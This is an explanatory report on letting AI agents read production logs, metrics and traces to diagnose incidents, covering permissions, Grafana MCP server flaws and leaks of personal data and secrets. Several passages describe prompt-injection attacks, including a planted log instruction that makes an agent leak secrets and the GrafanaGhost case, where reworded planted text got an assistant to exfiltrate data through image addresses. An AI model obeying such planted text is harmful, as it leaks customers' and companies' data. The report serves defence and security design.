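# Giving AI agents read access to production telemetry: diagnosis, risks and evaluation

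## What production telemetry is and how an AI agent uses it to diagnose a failure

Production telemetry is the data that a live software system emits about its own operation. It consists of logs, which are text records of single events; metrics, which are measurements repeated over time; and traces, which record the paths of individual requests through the services that handle them. Engineers read telemetry to find out why something failed, and companies now let AI agents read it too. An agent is a language model that chooses and calls tools over several steps to complete a task. Many of these agents have read-only access, so they can query the telemetry and report what they find, but they cannot restart a server or change a setting.

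The practice is new. *LLM4Log* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026) reviews 145 papers from 2020 to 2025 that apply language models to logs. Few date from before 2023, and the number of papers jumped in 2024 and rose again in 2025. About two-thirds of the work is on detecting anomalies or turning raw log lines into structured records. Work on root cause analysis (RCA), tracing an incident from its visible symptoms to the fault that started it, came later and is growing fast. All of this research belongs to the wider field of AIOps, the use of AI to detect, diagnose or repair failures in IT systems.

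### One failed checkout in logs, traces and metrics

The database company ClickHouse publishes a practice incident in which each kind of telemetry supplies part of the explanation. An online telescope shop runs on several services, which are small programs that call one another over a network. One takes the order, another converts currencies, and another charges the card. A customer tries to pay and the order fails.

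A log is a timestamped text record of one event. The frontend, the service behind the shop's web pages, logs that it could not place the order, with an error message that the card could not be charged because a Visa cache was full. (A cache is a store of data that a program keeps ready for reuse.) The message is a good clue, but it doesn't identify which service the cache belongs to. The engineers in the exercise first check the machines behind the frontend, which is the wrong place to look. They see nothing unusual and move on.

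A trace records the path of one request through several services. It consists of spans, each covering one unit of work, with a name, timings and attributes such as the web address and response code, as OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* explains. OpenTelemetry is an open-source standard for emitting telemetry, and the telescope shop is a modified copy of its demonstration shop. The engineers can use the failed order's trace to follow the request from the frontend to the payment service. The error starts there and passes back through the chain of services, which is why it appeared in the frontend's log.

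A metric is a measurement repeated over time, such as an error rate, the load on a processor or, in this case, the number of entries in the payment service's Visa cache. Plotted over a day, that number climbs for four to five hours until it reaches its limit of 100,000, when the errors begin, and then drops to zero. Memory and processor use in the payment service climb as well. No single request could have revealed this slow growth, but the metric doesn't show which customer lost an order. Ma and colleagues note that engineers rarely rely on logs alone, and read them alongside metrics, traces, records of past incidents, code, and runbooks, which are written instructions for handling known problems.

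### From alert to remediation

In ClickHouse's exercise, the customer support team reports the problem, but often the first sign is an alert. An alert is a rule over telemetry that notifies somebody when a value crosses a limit, for instance when more than two percent of payments fail within five minutes. If the alert points to a real problem, the team has an incident, which is an unplanned failure or degradation of a running service. The on-call engineer is the person who must respond, at any hour, and is often a site reliability engineer (SRE), who specializes in keeping services running.

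The engineer begins with triage, which means working out whether the alert is real, what broke and whom it affects. The engineer then does root cause analysis, followed by remediation, the change that ends the failure. The order varies in practice. For example, an engineer who sees payments fail minutes after a new release may well undo the release first and look for the cause later.

How far to trace a root cause is partly a matter of judgement. It is correct to say that the order failed because the cache was full. ClickHouse goes further and attributes the cache's growth to a change in the service's behaviour, "likely due to a deployment", without identifying the change. The depth matters because it determines the remedy. Restarting the payment service might delay further failures for a few hours, but stopping the cache from filling again requires knowing what made it grow.

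The monitoring company Datadog had the same problem with its own agent. In *How we built an AI SRE agent that investigates like a team*, Shan and Ratchford describe an alert about a program that kept crashing and restarting. An early version of the agent correctly reported that the program had run out of memory, but an engineer who knew only that might simply have added more. A later version investigated further and found that abnormally large messages had filled the memory.

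### How the agent works through a failure

A language model only produces text. To query a system, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies the arguments, for example to search for failed requests in the past hour. Software around the model runs the search and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes either another tool call or an answer. The tools often come from an MCP server, a program that offers tools and data to agents through a common interface called the Model Context Protocol. One server might expose a company's logs and another its ticket system. The credentials behind each server determine what data a query can access.

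*Trace a Failing Request End-to-End*, from the monitoring software company SigNoz, follows an assistant through a short investigation of this kind. The shop is again a version of OpenTelemetry's demonstration. A request to the checkout address has failed, and a user asks the assistant for the latest failed trace and the matching logs. (In an automated setup, the alert would start the investigation.) The assistant uses a tool to search traces. If the search finds nothing because the field has a different name in this system, the assistant can use another tool to list the existing names. It then fetches the full trace and searches for logs with the same trace identifier.

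The request ran for about nine seconds and ended in a server error. The cart, catalogue, currency and shipping services worked normally. The failure began in the payment service, which rejected the charge with a message about an invalid token. The message also included the customer's loyalty level, which was gold.

SigNoz concludes from this that the payment service rejects requests specifically when the loyalty level is gold. One failed request cannot support that, because it shows that a gold customer's payment failed but not whether silver customers' payments fail too. The obvious next query would test the hypothesis by counting failed and successful charges by loyalty level. ClickHouse's engineers make this kind of comparison in their exercise when they plot payment times by card type and find that Visa payments slowed down relative to Mastercard.

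In SigNoz's example, the program that simulates customers logged that the checkout was complete, because it writes that line even when the server returns an error. The assistant's output marks the line as misleading. An agent that had searched only that program's logs would have found a report of a successful purchase.

Datadog's agent runs the cycle many times. As Shan and Ratchford describe it, the agent forms several hypotheses about the cause and tests each with a targeted query. It drops those the data do not support and splits the rest into narrower hypotheses, until it has nothing left to test.

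Shan and Ratchford adopted this design after an earlier one failed. The older version called many tools and then asked a language model to summarise all the results at once. In one incident, a system that passes messages between services had fallen behind because saving its place in the queue had become slow. One of the agent's twelve tool calls found the slowdown, but others returned alarming, unrelated errors from another service, and the summary named the wrong cause. Shan and Ratchford chose this example to promote the newer version, but Palcuie (2026), who has no Datadog product to sell, describes a similar weakness. In the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie, a reliability engineer at the AI company Anthropic, rates the company's model Claude as superhuman at reading logs and traces but says it still struggles to tell causation from correlation. Benchmarks are needed to measure how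 often agents get the cause wrong.

At the end, the agent reports its conclusion to a person or another agent, usually in a ticket or a chat channel. Google's *AI in SRE* says engineers should also be able to see the agent's reasoning as it works and keep a lasting record of its actions, so that they can audit each decision afterwards.

This cycle creates a security risk because whatever a tool returns goes into the model's input as text, next to the operator's instructions, and the model cannot reliably tell the two apart. Prompt injection exploits this by placing text in an AI system's input to make the system follow someone other than its operator. *AI Agents for Incident Response*, a set of conference slides by Budichenko (2026), outlines an attack in which someone who needs no access to the agent gets an application to log a malicious instruction. When an incident occurs some time later,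 the agent reads the log, obeys the instruction and leaks secrets.

### The Kiro team's alarm at 2:33

The fullest public account of such an agent at work comes from the team behind Kiro, Amazon's AI coding product. The team runs the system that routes users' requests to various language models. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm that went off at 2:33 a.m. on a Sunday because one model's responses were stalling halfway through. Monitoring software opened a ticket, and a program that watches the ticket queue started an agent session. The agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds after the alarm.

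According to that diagnosis, the streams were stalling silently, customers were affected, and the cause was either a production bug or a problem with scaling capacity. The agent had ruled out the other hypotheses and recommended a next step. The on-call engineer read the brief, decided between escalating and addressing the bug, and answered in one sentence. Somarouthu calls the diagnosis "defensible", which seems fair. In those minutes, the agent had done good triage and laid out the remaining choice clearly, but it had not settled on a root cause, since two quite different explanations were still possible.

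The system consists of Kiro's ordinary command-line agent, a configuration file, a set of MCP servers, and a library of 107 playbooks, each written for one kind of situation. The agent's input holds only the library's index, and the agent opens a playbook when a ticket matches it. Somarouthu reports that loading all the runbooks at once fails at about the tenth, because instructions for alarms that never fired crowd the input. When a judgement is ambiguous, the system asks models from three providers and collects more evidence if they disagree. Every claim the agent posts links to the query behind it, so an engineer can check the claim without repeating the investigation.

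A case from the week before better shows what the agent adds. An alarm on another new model looked like a model-wide capacity shortage. The agent matched each error to the record of where its request had gone, and found that 96.5% of the errors came from two of the cells, the separate units that serve traffic. (Somarouthu also says the other cells had no errors, which leaves the other 3.5% unexplained.) The remaining hypothesis was that the cells had uneven quotas, and checking it exposed a hidden bug in another system that the service depends on. An engineer could have done the same matching by hand, but probably not across dozens of accounts during a weekend incident.

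Somarouthu describes the agent's reads, which make up 96.9% of its tool calls, as safe and reversible. The agent also posts to tickets, files requests with other teams, drafts new playbooks and corrects documentation that misled it. The team does not give it control over the running service. Its access to the team's cloud accounts is read-only, calls that are not reads can require approval, and the engineer decides what to do with a diagnosis. People also review the playbooks that the agent drafts.

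The weak spot was the agent's memory. When an engineer corrects the agent, the system stores the correction as a lesson and inserts it into every future session. Somarouthu admits that the part of the system that captures these lessons once accepted any pending text, so raw ticket comments became lessons for later sessions. Unvetted text was therefore treated as an instruction without any attack, even though the agent could not change the production service.

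It is a company's account of its own product, and the team picked the incidents, so it is more useful as a description of how the parts of such a system fit together than as evidence of how often the system is right.

### Who sells and uses these agents

By late 2026 such agents are an ordinary product. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, bills incident investigations at $0.0083 per agent-second, or just under $30 an hour. At that rate, one agent working for as long as the Kiro investigation took would cost about $6.76. PagerDuty, whose software calls on-call engineers to incidents, has an SRE agent that does the initial triage. InfoQ's *Atlassian Automates Root Cause Analysis by Correlating Metrics, Logs and Traces* (2026) reports that the software company Atlassian has outlined a system that combines metrics, logs, traces and a map of its services into a ranked list of likely causes. Stevens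 (2026), in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*, reports that the start-up NeuBird launched an agent at an AWS conference in December that acts as incident commander, the person who normally coordinates everyone else, and brings people in when it needs their judgement. AI developers also use the agents on their own systems. Anthropic's *Claude on call* describes Claude as the first responder when the company's automated process for testing and releasing code breaks down, and offers other teams a kit for setting up a read-only version. Nearly all of this comes from companies describing their own tools, and Stevens's article is an interview with NeuBird's president from sponsored event coverage. These sources are good evidence that the agents are on sale and that named firms use them, but they give little information about how many companies depend on them day to day.

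### Why reading alone carries risk

Companies start with read-only access mainly because an agent that can only read cannot delete a database. This restriction protects the system only from the agent's direct actions.

Telemetry contains untrusted fields, which are parts whose content an outsider can choose. OpenTelemetry's list of example span attributes includes a request's URL, its query string and the text that identifies the browser. The sender of the request chooses all three. Many systems also log the username when a login fails, and the person trying to log in chooses that too. A human reader would probably dismiss an odd sentence in one of these fields as junk, but an agent may take it for an instruction or for evidence, and false evidence is enough to mislead a diagnosis.

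Telemetry also contains data about users and the system itself. In SigNoz's example, the log lines for a single failed payment include a user identifier, the amount and a full card number, and the assistant prints them all in its answer. ClickHouse's demo shop attaches customers' email addresses to its spans so that an engineer can look up one person's visit and replay it on screen. Both demonstrations use invented customers, but real services log this kind of data too, often because a developer once needed it to find a bug. Error messages add file names, service names and software components, which together give a partial map of the system. Once an agent has run its query, copies of all this can end up in the model's input, the agent's own records and a ticket that many employees can open.

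Finally, a person or another agent acts on the report. AWS describes a setup in which a second agent uses the first agent's diagnosis to change the code and open a pull request, a proposed change that a developer must approve before it goes live. LaunchDarkly's *Stories from the Factory Floor* describes three agents that take an alert to an open pull request without routine human involvement. In chains like these, the investigating agent's mistakes can reach the code even if it has no write access, because the next agent does. The legal-services company LegalZoom keeps its incident agent read-only by default, but even without an attacker, repeated runs of that agent once posted conflicting findings and duplicate pull requests.

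## Choosing what the agent may read and which credentials it holds

An agent can read whatever its credentials allow, so whoever grants access has to decide what those credentials cover and who may use them. Grafana, an open-source platform, is a good example because it brings metrics, logs and traces from many data stores into one set of charts and alerts. Its maker, Grafana Labs, publishes mcp-grafana, an MCP server that lets an agent query those stores. The server usually logs in to Grafana with the token of a service account, an identity that belongs to a program rather than a person.

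### Which data stores to open

Diagnosing the failed order in ClickHouse's telescope shop required a log, a trace and a metric. Many Grafana users keep these in three stores: Loki for logs, Tempo for traces and Prometheus for metrics. An administrator can let the service account query only named stores, or use a wildcard that covers every store, including any added later. Naming the stores takes more work, but the server's manual, Grafana Labs' *Grafana MCP server*, lists the minimum permissions for each tool. For a simpler setup, the manual suggests the built-in Editor role but warns that it grants broad read and write access. That role is a poor choice for a production system, because the agent could then change dashboards and alerts that it only needs to read.

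Metrics are the easiest store to open to the agent because they are mostly numbers. Logs and traces need more thought because they contain users' data and text from outsiders. The server can also query SQL databases such as MySQL and PostgreSQL, where a company may keep its orders and customer records. Those tools are off by default, and turning them on needs a stronger reason still. An agent that can follow a failed payment through a trace will rarely also need the customer's row in the orders table.

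Another setting removes the query tools, so the agent can only list stores, metric names and table layouts. That suits an assistant that helps engineers find telemetry, but an agent cannot diagnose a failure from names and layouts alone.

### A separate identity or the engineer's own

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent has its own identity, and an administrator assigns it to resource groups, Azure's containers for related resources. According to Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, it has no permissions unless someone assigns it to a group. AWS similarly runs its DevOps agent in workspaces called Agent Spaces. According to AWS's *What are DevOps Agent Spaces?*, each space has dedicated roles that reach only specific accounts and resources.

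An agent with its own identity can work when an alarm goes off at 2:33 a.m. and no engineer has logged in. Its access can be much narrower than any engineer's, and an administrator can revoke it without locking anybody out. The drawback is that everyone who can question the agent indirectly gets its access. An employee with no right to see payment logs could ask the agent about them, and the data store's records would show only that the agent had read them.

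If the agent uses the engineer's identity instead, that problem mostly goes away. Datadog's MCP server supports this, and Mintive's *Datadog MCP setup* notes that users see only what their role allows, and Datadog's audit log records who ran each tool. However, on-call engineers can often restart services and change settings, and the agent inherits those permissions. Datadog's *MCP Server* describes a partial remedy, which is that administrators can block an AI client from actions the same user may take elsewhere in Datadog.

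A separate identity with narrow permissions is better for investigations that start automatically. If an engineer starts and watches the session, the engineer's own identity is better, provided that the write tools are off.

### Limits by service, customer and time

Read access to a log store usually exposes the logs of every service in it. The best place to restrict that access is the store itself, because the limit then applies whichever tool the agent uses. Grafana Labs describes rules for Loki that limit a team to the logs from its own part of a cluster, or hide sensitive streams from most users. Datadog can restrict a role to the logs that match a given search.

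Where the store has no such rules, mcp-grafana can apply its own filter. The operator sets a condition, for example that the environment must be production, and the server adds it to every Loki query. Loki returns only records that meet all the conditions in a query, so the agent can narrow the results further but cannot widen them. The server rejects any query it cannot parse. However, Grafana Labs' *Command-line flags* warns that the filter covers only the Loki tools. The restriction holds only if the operator also switches off the other tools that can return log data, including the general-purpose API tool and the one that draws charts as images.

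Limiting an agent's access by customer is harder because log labels tend to name a service or an environment, while the customer's identifier is inside the log line. A company that stores each customer's logs separately can give the agent access to one customer's logs at a time, but the agent may then be unable to diagnose the problem. In SigNoz's example, the question was whether payments failed only for gold customers, which an agent with access to one customer's records could not have answered.

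Limiting how far back the agent can read causes the same problem. An agent that could see only the last hour would have missed most of the slow growth of the telescope shop's cache. Comparing today's traffic with the same hour last week requires even older data.

### Caps on query size and cost

An agent can send queries much faster than a person can, and during an incident its queries compete with those of the engineers working on the same problem. Grafana Labs warns that a log search with a broad filter over a long period can scan terabytes. By default, its server returns at most 100 log lines per query. The server also has a check, off by default, that estimates how much data a search would scan and can reject any search that would scan more than 100 GiB or cover more than 24 hours. A trial mode records the queries that the check would have blocked but runs them anyway, so a team can see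 the effect before enforcing it. When the enforced check blocks a query, it returns advice that the agent can use to rewrite the query and try again.

The cost check cannot also serve as an access limit, because it allows queries it cannot evaluate. The 24-hour limit applies to the time range of each search, so an agent could still read a month of logs one day at a time.

Caps on query results can also mislead the agent. If a service logs thousands of errors a minute, the 100 lines returned may all describe symptoms, while the line that explains them is beyond the cap. An agent that treats an incomplete result as the full record may rule out the right cause. The Grafana server requests one line more than its limit so it can detect incomplete results.

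### A record of every query

A record of the agent's queries lets an engineer check how it reached its diagnosis and, after an incident, lets a security team find out what it read. AWS records its agent's activity in a journal that nobody can alter and in CloudTrail, the general audit log for AWS accounts.

The main argument against a full record is that queries can contain sensitive data too. If an agent searches for a customer's email address, the address appears in the record. For this reason, mcp-grafana leaves the arguments of tool calls out of its traces by default. The traces then show when the agent searched the logs but not what it searched for, which is too little for an investigation. Recording the arguments and letting only a few people read them seems the better compromise for production.

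Recording everything can expose credentials. According to Aikido's *mcp-grafana is vulnerable to Insertion of Sensitive Information into Log File* (2026), versions 0.3.0 to 0.15.0 of the Grafana server wrote complete outgoing requests to the server's log when an operator turned on the debug setting. These requests included the service account's token in plain text, so anyone who could read the log could act as the service account. If the company collected the server's logs in the store that the agent searches, the agent could read the token too. Version 0.15.1 removes sensitive headers before logging, but upgrading does not erase old log lines, so an operator who used the debug setting on an affected version should also replace the token.

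### Why the server has to enforce read-only access

A team can instruct the agent in its prompt not to change anything. This may keep a well-functioning agent on task, but the model may misapply the instruction or follow a different one that an outsider planted in a log. A permission check does not depend on the model's judgement. For example, Datadog's server checks permissions on every tool call and rejects a read-only user's call to a write tool.

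In a hypothetical example from Matsuzaki and Mooney's *Understanding MCP security*, an engineer asks for a list of storage buckets that nobody has used for 90 days. Someone has tampered with the MCP server's tool definitions, so the server fetches the list and then deletes the buckets. The engineer sees only the list. The server can delete the buckets because its credentials allow it. If they were read-only, the cloud provider would refuse the deletion.

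A tool's name does not reliably show what it can do. In mcp-grafana, the tool for querying SQL databases passes on whatever the agent writes, including a command to delete a table. Grafana runs the query with the database credentials in its own configuration, so a service account that may only "query" could still destroy data. The server's read-only mode removes this tool but keeps the tools for Prometheus, Loki and Tempo, because their query languages have no commands for changing data.

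Product labels need checking too. Microsoft recommends the Reader level of Azure's agent for read-only diagnostics. But at every level, Microsoft also gives the agent the Monitoring Contributor role, which lets it close alerts and change monitoring settings across a whole subscription, a larger unit than a resource group. If its diagnosis is wrong, the agent could close an alert that would have woken an engineer.

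AWS says its DevOps agent limits its own actions even when its role would allow more. AWS still advises customers to keep the role narrow, so that a single configuration mistake is not enough to cause harm.

### Why one write tool changes the whole session

An agent session with a read-only telemetry server is not read-only if it also includes a tool that can deploy code. A false or malicious log line can lead the agent to make a harmful deployment. The telemetry server cannot prevent this because the deployment call goes to a different tool.

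An optional tool in mcp-grafana sends a question to Grafana's own AI assistant and returns the answer. Because the assistant can make changes while it works, Grafana Labs treats the tool as a write tool and removes it in read-only mode.

Azure's agent can gain write access partway through a session. When its own identity lacks a permission, it can ask an administrator to lend it their credentials. Microsoft's *Agent Permissions* says that during a deep investigation, the agent reuses those credentials for all operations in that task. An administrator who means to approve one command may therefore be approving several.

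AWS separates read access from the ability to make changes more clearly. Its DevOps agent could not change resources until August 2026. A customer who wants it to do so must register a separate role for actions and then enable them (Takayama, 2026, *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*). The agent can change only what that role's permissions allow.

A company can go further and use two sessions. One reads telemetry and writes a diagnosis, and the other receives the diagnosis and holds the write credentials. This keeps raw log text away from those credentials. The diagnosis may still repeat a false claim from a log, so the second session needs a check, such as a person's approval.

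### Flaws in Grafana's MCP server

An MCP server holds credentials and often runs inside a company's network, so a flaw in it can let an outsider use those credentials and reach that network. *Valid, But Never Issued* (Fogel, September 2026) describes two such flaws in mcp-grafana.

The first was session spoofing. When an agent connects over a network, each request carries a session identifier that helps the server track the conversation. The affected releases, all before version 1.1.0, checked only that the identifier had the right format. Anyone who could reach the server could make up an identifier and run the server's tools with the service account's access to Grafana. A server running locally on an engineer's machine, without listening on a network, was not exposed.

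Grafana Labs regarded this as a missing feature rather than a vulnerability, because the server had never authenticated its callers. But on August 10, eight days after Fogel's company reported the problem, it released version 1.1.0, which lets an operator require a secret token from every caller. The token is optional, so upgrading alone is not enough. In version 2.1.1, from October, a server without a token still starts on an externally reachable address and only logs a security error. Grafana Labs plans to prevent such a server from starting in a future major release.

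The second flaw was server-side request forgery, in which a caller makes a server send requests to addresses the caller chooses. It took two attempts to fix. The July advisory, Grafana Labs' *Grafana MCP server-side request forgery via X-Grafana-URL header* (2026), reported that an outsider could make the server send its service-account token to another address. Version 0.17.1 stopped the server from sending the token, but it would still send the request and return the reply.

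A caller could therefore use the server to reach internal systems, possibly including the cloud metadata service, which gives a machine its cloud credentials. Fogel retrieved decoy credentials this way in a test environment, but notes that not every real deployment could reach such a service. The August advisory, Grafana Labs' *Grafana MCP server-side request forgery via X-Grafana-URL header (grafana_api_request)* (2026), rates the flaw's severity 9.1 out of 10 and lists 1.1.0 as the first fixed version. That version removed the setting that let callers choose the address, according to the release notes in NewReleases' *github grafana/mcp-grafana v1.1.0*.

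The setting has since returned as an option for companies that run many Grafana instances. It is off by default, and operators can restrict it to a list of approved addresses. Grafana Labs warns that without that list, callers can again direct requests to internal services, so most operators should leave the setting off.

Narrow permissions would have helped with only one of these flaws. A caller who spoofed a session could access only what the service account could access in Grafana, so a narrower account would have reduced the loss. The forged requests went to other systems, where Grafana's permissions do not apply, so only limits on the server's network connections could have contained them.

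### A permission table for a checkout agent

Suppose the telescope shop keeps its telemetry in Prometheus, Loki and Tempo, and wants an agent that diagnoses failed checkouts. The agent has its own service account. Each row of the table starts with a question the agent must answer. The permission names come from Grafana Labs' *MCP tools reference*.

| Question | What the agent may read | Main permission and scope |
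|---|---|---|
| Which alert fired, and is it still active? | Alert rules for checkout | `alert.rules:read` on the checkout folder |
| When did the failures begin, and what changed beforehand? | Production metrics | `datasources:query` on the Prometheus store |
| Where did the failed request first go wrong? | Production traces | `datasources:query` on the Tempo store |
| What error did that service record? | Logs of the frontend and of each service that handles an order | `datasources:query` on the Loki store, with an enforced filter on service names |
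| Did a new release come just before the failure? | Release markers on the charts | `annotations:read` |
| Which measurements does the team watch? | The checkout dashboard | `dashboards:read` on that dashboard |

The release markers help only if the team records its deployments in Grafana. The agent gets no access to SQL databases, administrative tools or write tools, because none of the questions requires them. The operator also has to switch off the API, image and snapshot tools, since these could return log data that the filter excludes.

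The table's service filter covers only logs, so the agent can read every service's data in the metrics and trace stores. A shop that finds this unacceptable could put the checkout services' traces in a separate store, but the agent would then be unable to follow a request that fails in a service outside that group.

### What narrow access costs

An agent cannot find a cause in data it cannot read. If the telescope shop had given the agent only the frontend's logs, it would have seen the error message but no record from the payment service, where the error began. Read access should therefore cover the services a request passes through, including those that other teams own. Source code, past incidents and deployment records can matter as much as telemetry, and the benchmark ORCA-bench tests how agents perform without source code.

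Some gaps in an agent's access are easier for it to notice than others. AWS warns that its agent may see a resource on the system map but lack permission to read its details. With the enforced log filter in mcp-grafana, however, a query for a forbidden service returns nothing, as if the service had logged nothing. An agent could easily conclude that the service was healthy.

The server lets an operator add a note to the instructions that every connecting agent receives. The operator could use it to list the services whose logs the agent cannot see and tell the agent to report those services as unchecked. A prompt is suitable here because the filter still blocks those logs if the model ignores the note.

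The query record can then guide changes to the agent's access. If the agent repeatedly searches for a payment provider's logs and gets nothing, the team has a concrete reason to consider granting access to them. The team can probably revoke access to any store the agent hasn't queried in months of incidents.

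## Keeping personal data and secrets from leaking through the agent

Even with the narrow permissions in the table above, the checkout agent can read the logs of every service that handles an order. Those logs will hold some personal data and perhaps a few passwords or access tokens, which programs use instead of passwords. Anyone who copies a token can usually use it until it expires or someone cancels it.

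### How sensitive values get into logs

Developers log some personal data on purpose, such as user identifiers and IP addresses. *Protecting Privacy in Software Logs* (2024) reports that 86% of 45 surveyed industry experts considered IP addresses sensitive, and that these addresses appear in 80% of logs. *SDLog* (Aghili, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined 32,000 lines from 16 public log datasets. In the median dataset, about a third of the line formats contained something sensitive, such as an address, a file path or an identifier.

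Passwords and tokens mostly get into telemetry by accident. Websites normally hash a password, converting it into a string that lets them check a login without storing the password itself. In 2018 Twitter disclosed that a bug had written passwords to an internal log before hashing them. The company said nobody appeared to have accessed the log improperly (Fortune, 2018).

An error log at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase collected the names, email addresses and readable passwords of 3,420 customers. The sign-up form loaded only partly for people who had disabled JavaScript, and what they entered went to the log, according to the summary of the company's post-mortem in PortSwigger's *Think disabling JavaScript makes you more secure?* An agent that investigates failures reads many error logs, so it is especially likely to come across such leaks.

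Monitoring tools have the same weakness. The debug setting in mcp-grafana exposed a token. According to Vulners' *CVE-2026-32598 OneUptime*, the monitoring product OneUptime logged password-reset links with the secret part readable, at a log level that is on by default in production. CIRCL's *Insertion of Sensitive Information into Log File*, a page in a public database of software flaws, lists 1,833 vulnerabilities of this type. A log can even contain another company's data. Grafana Labs once reported that a bug in its cloud service could write parts of one customer's metrics to a different customer's error log.

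Attackers know that logs are worth stealing. On November 24, 2026, the ad-tracking company RedTrack told its customers that an intruder had reached a log store holding API keys, session tokens and advertising-network tokens (Zoltan, 2026, *RedTrack Breach*).

### Where a value goes after the agent reads it

An engineer can read a log without copying the access tokens in it, but an agent copies whatever it reads into the model's input. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17,022 skills, which are add-on packages for agents. Debug logging accounted for 73.5% of the vulnerabilities found, because the software around an agent passes the model whatever a program prints.

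Ma and colleagues point out in their review that the model's input goes to an outside provider unless the company runs the model itself. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) lists other places where a copy can remain, including the stored conversation, the agent's execution traces, messages to other agents and the output users see.

An attacker stole such copies from Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. The company kept traces of its agent's sessions, which it had permission to use for training, in a storage area it shared with the model provider Fireworks. According to Foma's (2026) note on Cursor's November incident update, an access key leaked on Fireworks' side and the attacker used it to copy the traces. Fewer than 0.01% of customers had traces containing unredacted credentials, but these were enough for the attacker to get into Cursor's internal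 systems and plant a malicious extension that up to 5,000 users could have received. The stolen traces came from coding sessions, but an agent that reads logs leaves the same kind of trace.

Copies also end up in files that are easy to overlook. The open-source agent Hermes saved complete requests, including the access token, when its API calls failed. Its export function excluded the obvious files, such as logs and transcripts, but included these saved requests. Foma found seven of them on one installation, each containing a live token.

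A ticket or chat message widens the audience further. If an automated agent had run SigNoz's investigation, it would have posted the customer's full card number in one. Secrets can reach customer support in a similar way. Tangem, which sells hardware wallets for cryptocurrency, disclosed in December 2024 that its mobile app had written private keys to its logs. Anyone with a private key can move the owner's money. *Secrets in Logs* (nchika, 2026) recounts that the app did not send its logs anywhere automatically, but attached them when a user contacted support.

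### GrafanaGhost

Data can also go directly to an outsider if the program that displays the agent's answer loads an image or a link. A browser shows an image by requesting it from the address in the text. If that address has data appended to it, whoever runs the server receives the data with the request. Some chat programs also fetch links automatically to show a preview.

In April 2026 the security company Noma Security reported an attack of this kind, which it named GrafanaGhost, on Grafana's AI assistant. According to CyberScoop's *‘GrafanaGhost’ bypasses Grafana’s AI defenses without leaving a trace*, an attacker without a login could plant instructions in material the assistant reads. The instructions told the assistant to include an image from the attacker's server in its answer, with the targeted company's data in the image address. A flaw in Grafana's check on image addresses let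 some outside addresses through. The model detected and refused Noma's first attempts, but complied after the researchers changed the wording.

The attack did not need write access. The assistant read some data and wrote an answer, as any read-only agent does.

Grafana Labs fixed the image renderer in its Markdown component, which turns the assistant's text into a formatted page. The company says that no data leaked from its cloud service and that there is no evidence anyone exploited the flaw.

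Noma and Grafana Labs disagree about how much a user had to do for the attack to work. In SecurityWeek's *GrafanaGhost*, Noma describes the theft as automatic, with "zero user interaction". Joe McManus, Grafana Labs' chief information security officer, replied that the user would "have to repeatedly instruct our AI assistant to follow malicious instructions", even after the assistant had flagged them. Noma insisted that the attack took fewer than two steps and showed no warning, according to a summary on daily.dev.

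"Zero" seems too strong, since SecurityWeek says the attack starts when a user interacts with a log entry. It is harder to judge whether the assistant warned that user, because neither CyberScoop nor SecurityWeek mentions an independent test. Bradley Smith of the security company BeyondTrust told SecurityWeek that the technique was well known and that its success would depend on the installation, for example whether the network restricts outgoing connections.

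Grafana Labs' defence depends on a person seeing a warning and stopping. When an alarm starts an agent at 2:33 a.m., nobody is there to see the warning, and an engineer who opens the agent's ticket later may load an image just by viewing the page. Whether or not Grafana Labs is right, a team should stop its ticket and chat systems from loading outside images and link previews in an agent's messages.

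### Keeping the value out of the log

The most reliable remedy is never to log sensitive values. A password is easy to recognise in the code because it sits in a field with a name such as "password". Once a program has written it into a sentence, it may be an arbitrary string with nothing to mark it. nchika makes this point about filters applied late in the process, which can recognise secrets only by the shape of the text. Secrets also enter telemetry in several places, such as tracing libraries, crash reports and error messages that repeat the user's input, so if only one is fixed, secrets can still leak through the others.

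Foma likewise concludes that the repair has to happen when software captures the data. Hermes now masks the token in the requests it saves.

This remedy has limits. A company cannot easily change what other people's software logs. A fix also leaves old log lines in place, as with mcp-grafana, so the team still has to replace any working token in those lines. Some personal data has to stay in the logs in some form, because engineers cannot tell which customers a fault affects if the logs identify no one.

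### Redaction and what it misses

Redaction removes or replaces sensitive values before anyone stores or reads the data. A company can do it at collection, between the running services and the log store. This protects the store and everything that reads from it, but engineers lose the original values too.

The alternative is to redact when the agent reads. Engineers keep the full records, but the store still contains the secrets, and the protection works only if every path to the model runs through the redactor. Foma tested for such a bypass by planting a fake token in a Hermes installation and running an incident-response tool that reads the saved files directly. The token came out unchanged because the tool skipped the cleaning that Hermes applies to exports.

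The speed of redaction is not much of an obstacle. *Redacting Personal Data* (Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared four designs on short synthetic résumés. The fastest design that caught everything took about 13 milliseconds per résumé, while a typical model call took more than nine seconds. At that rate, redacting 10,000 log lines of 100 characters each would take roughly 26 seconds on one processor core, which is tolerable in a 13-minute investigation.

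Accuracy is the bigger problem. Most log redaction relies on regular expressions, patterns that describe the shape of a value, such as four numbers separated by dots for an IP address. Aghili and colleagues collected 41 such patterns from research papers and three large companies. The patterns with the best balance between misses and false matches matched 85.1% of IP addresses, 72% of usernames and only 23.5% of identifiers. A looser pattern matched 99.7% of the IP addresses, but two-thirds of its matches were wrong, so using it would also redact other numbers that a diagnosis might need.

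Small details in how the patterns were written and ordered made large differences in what they caught. One pattern for MAC addresses, which identify network hardware, found none because it matched only addresses that were alone on a line. After a minor correction, it found all of them. The share of web addresses caught ranged from 9.4% to 99.2% depending on the order in which the patterns ran.

Aghili and colleagues also trained a language model to recognise sensitive values. On sets of logs it had not seen before, it caught 91.2% of them overall, but only about half of those in macOS logs. After further training on 100 labelled lines from the system being tested, the overall figure rose to 99.5%. Labelling some of its own log lines is therefore well worth a company's effort, and a second labelled batch would let it measure how often the model misses sensitive values in its logs. The study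 did not cover passwords or tokens, so a team should not apply these rates to them.

Results on other kinds of text vary widely. Microsoft's redaction tool, Presidio, caught all the personal data in the résumés that Yashwant and colleagues tested, though they expect it to miss some in messier text. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) reports such misses in real tutoring transcripts. A system based on Presidio missed 159 names, and 65% of the messages it redacted contained redactions of things that were not personal data.

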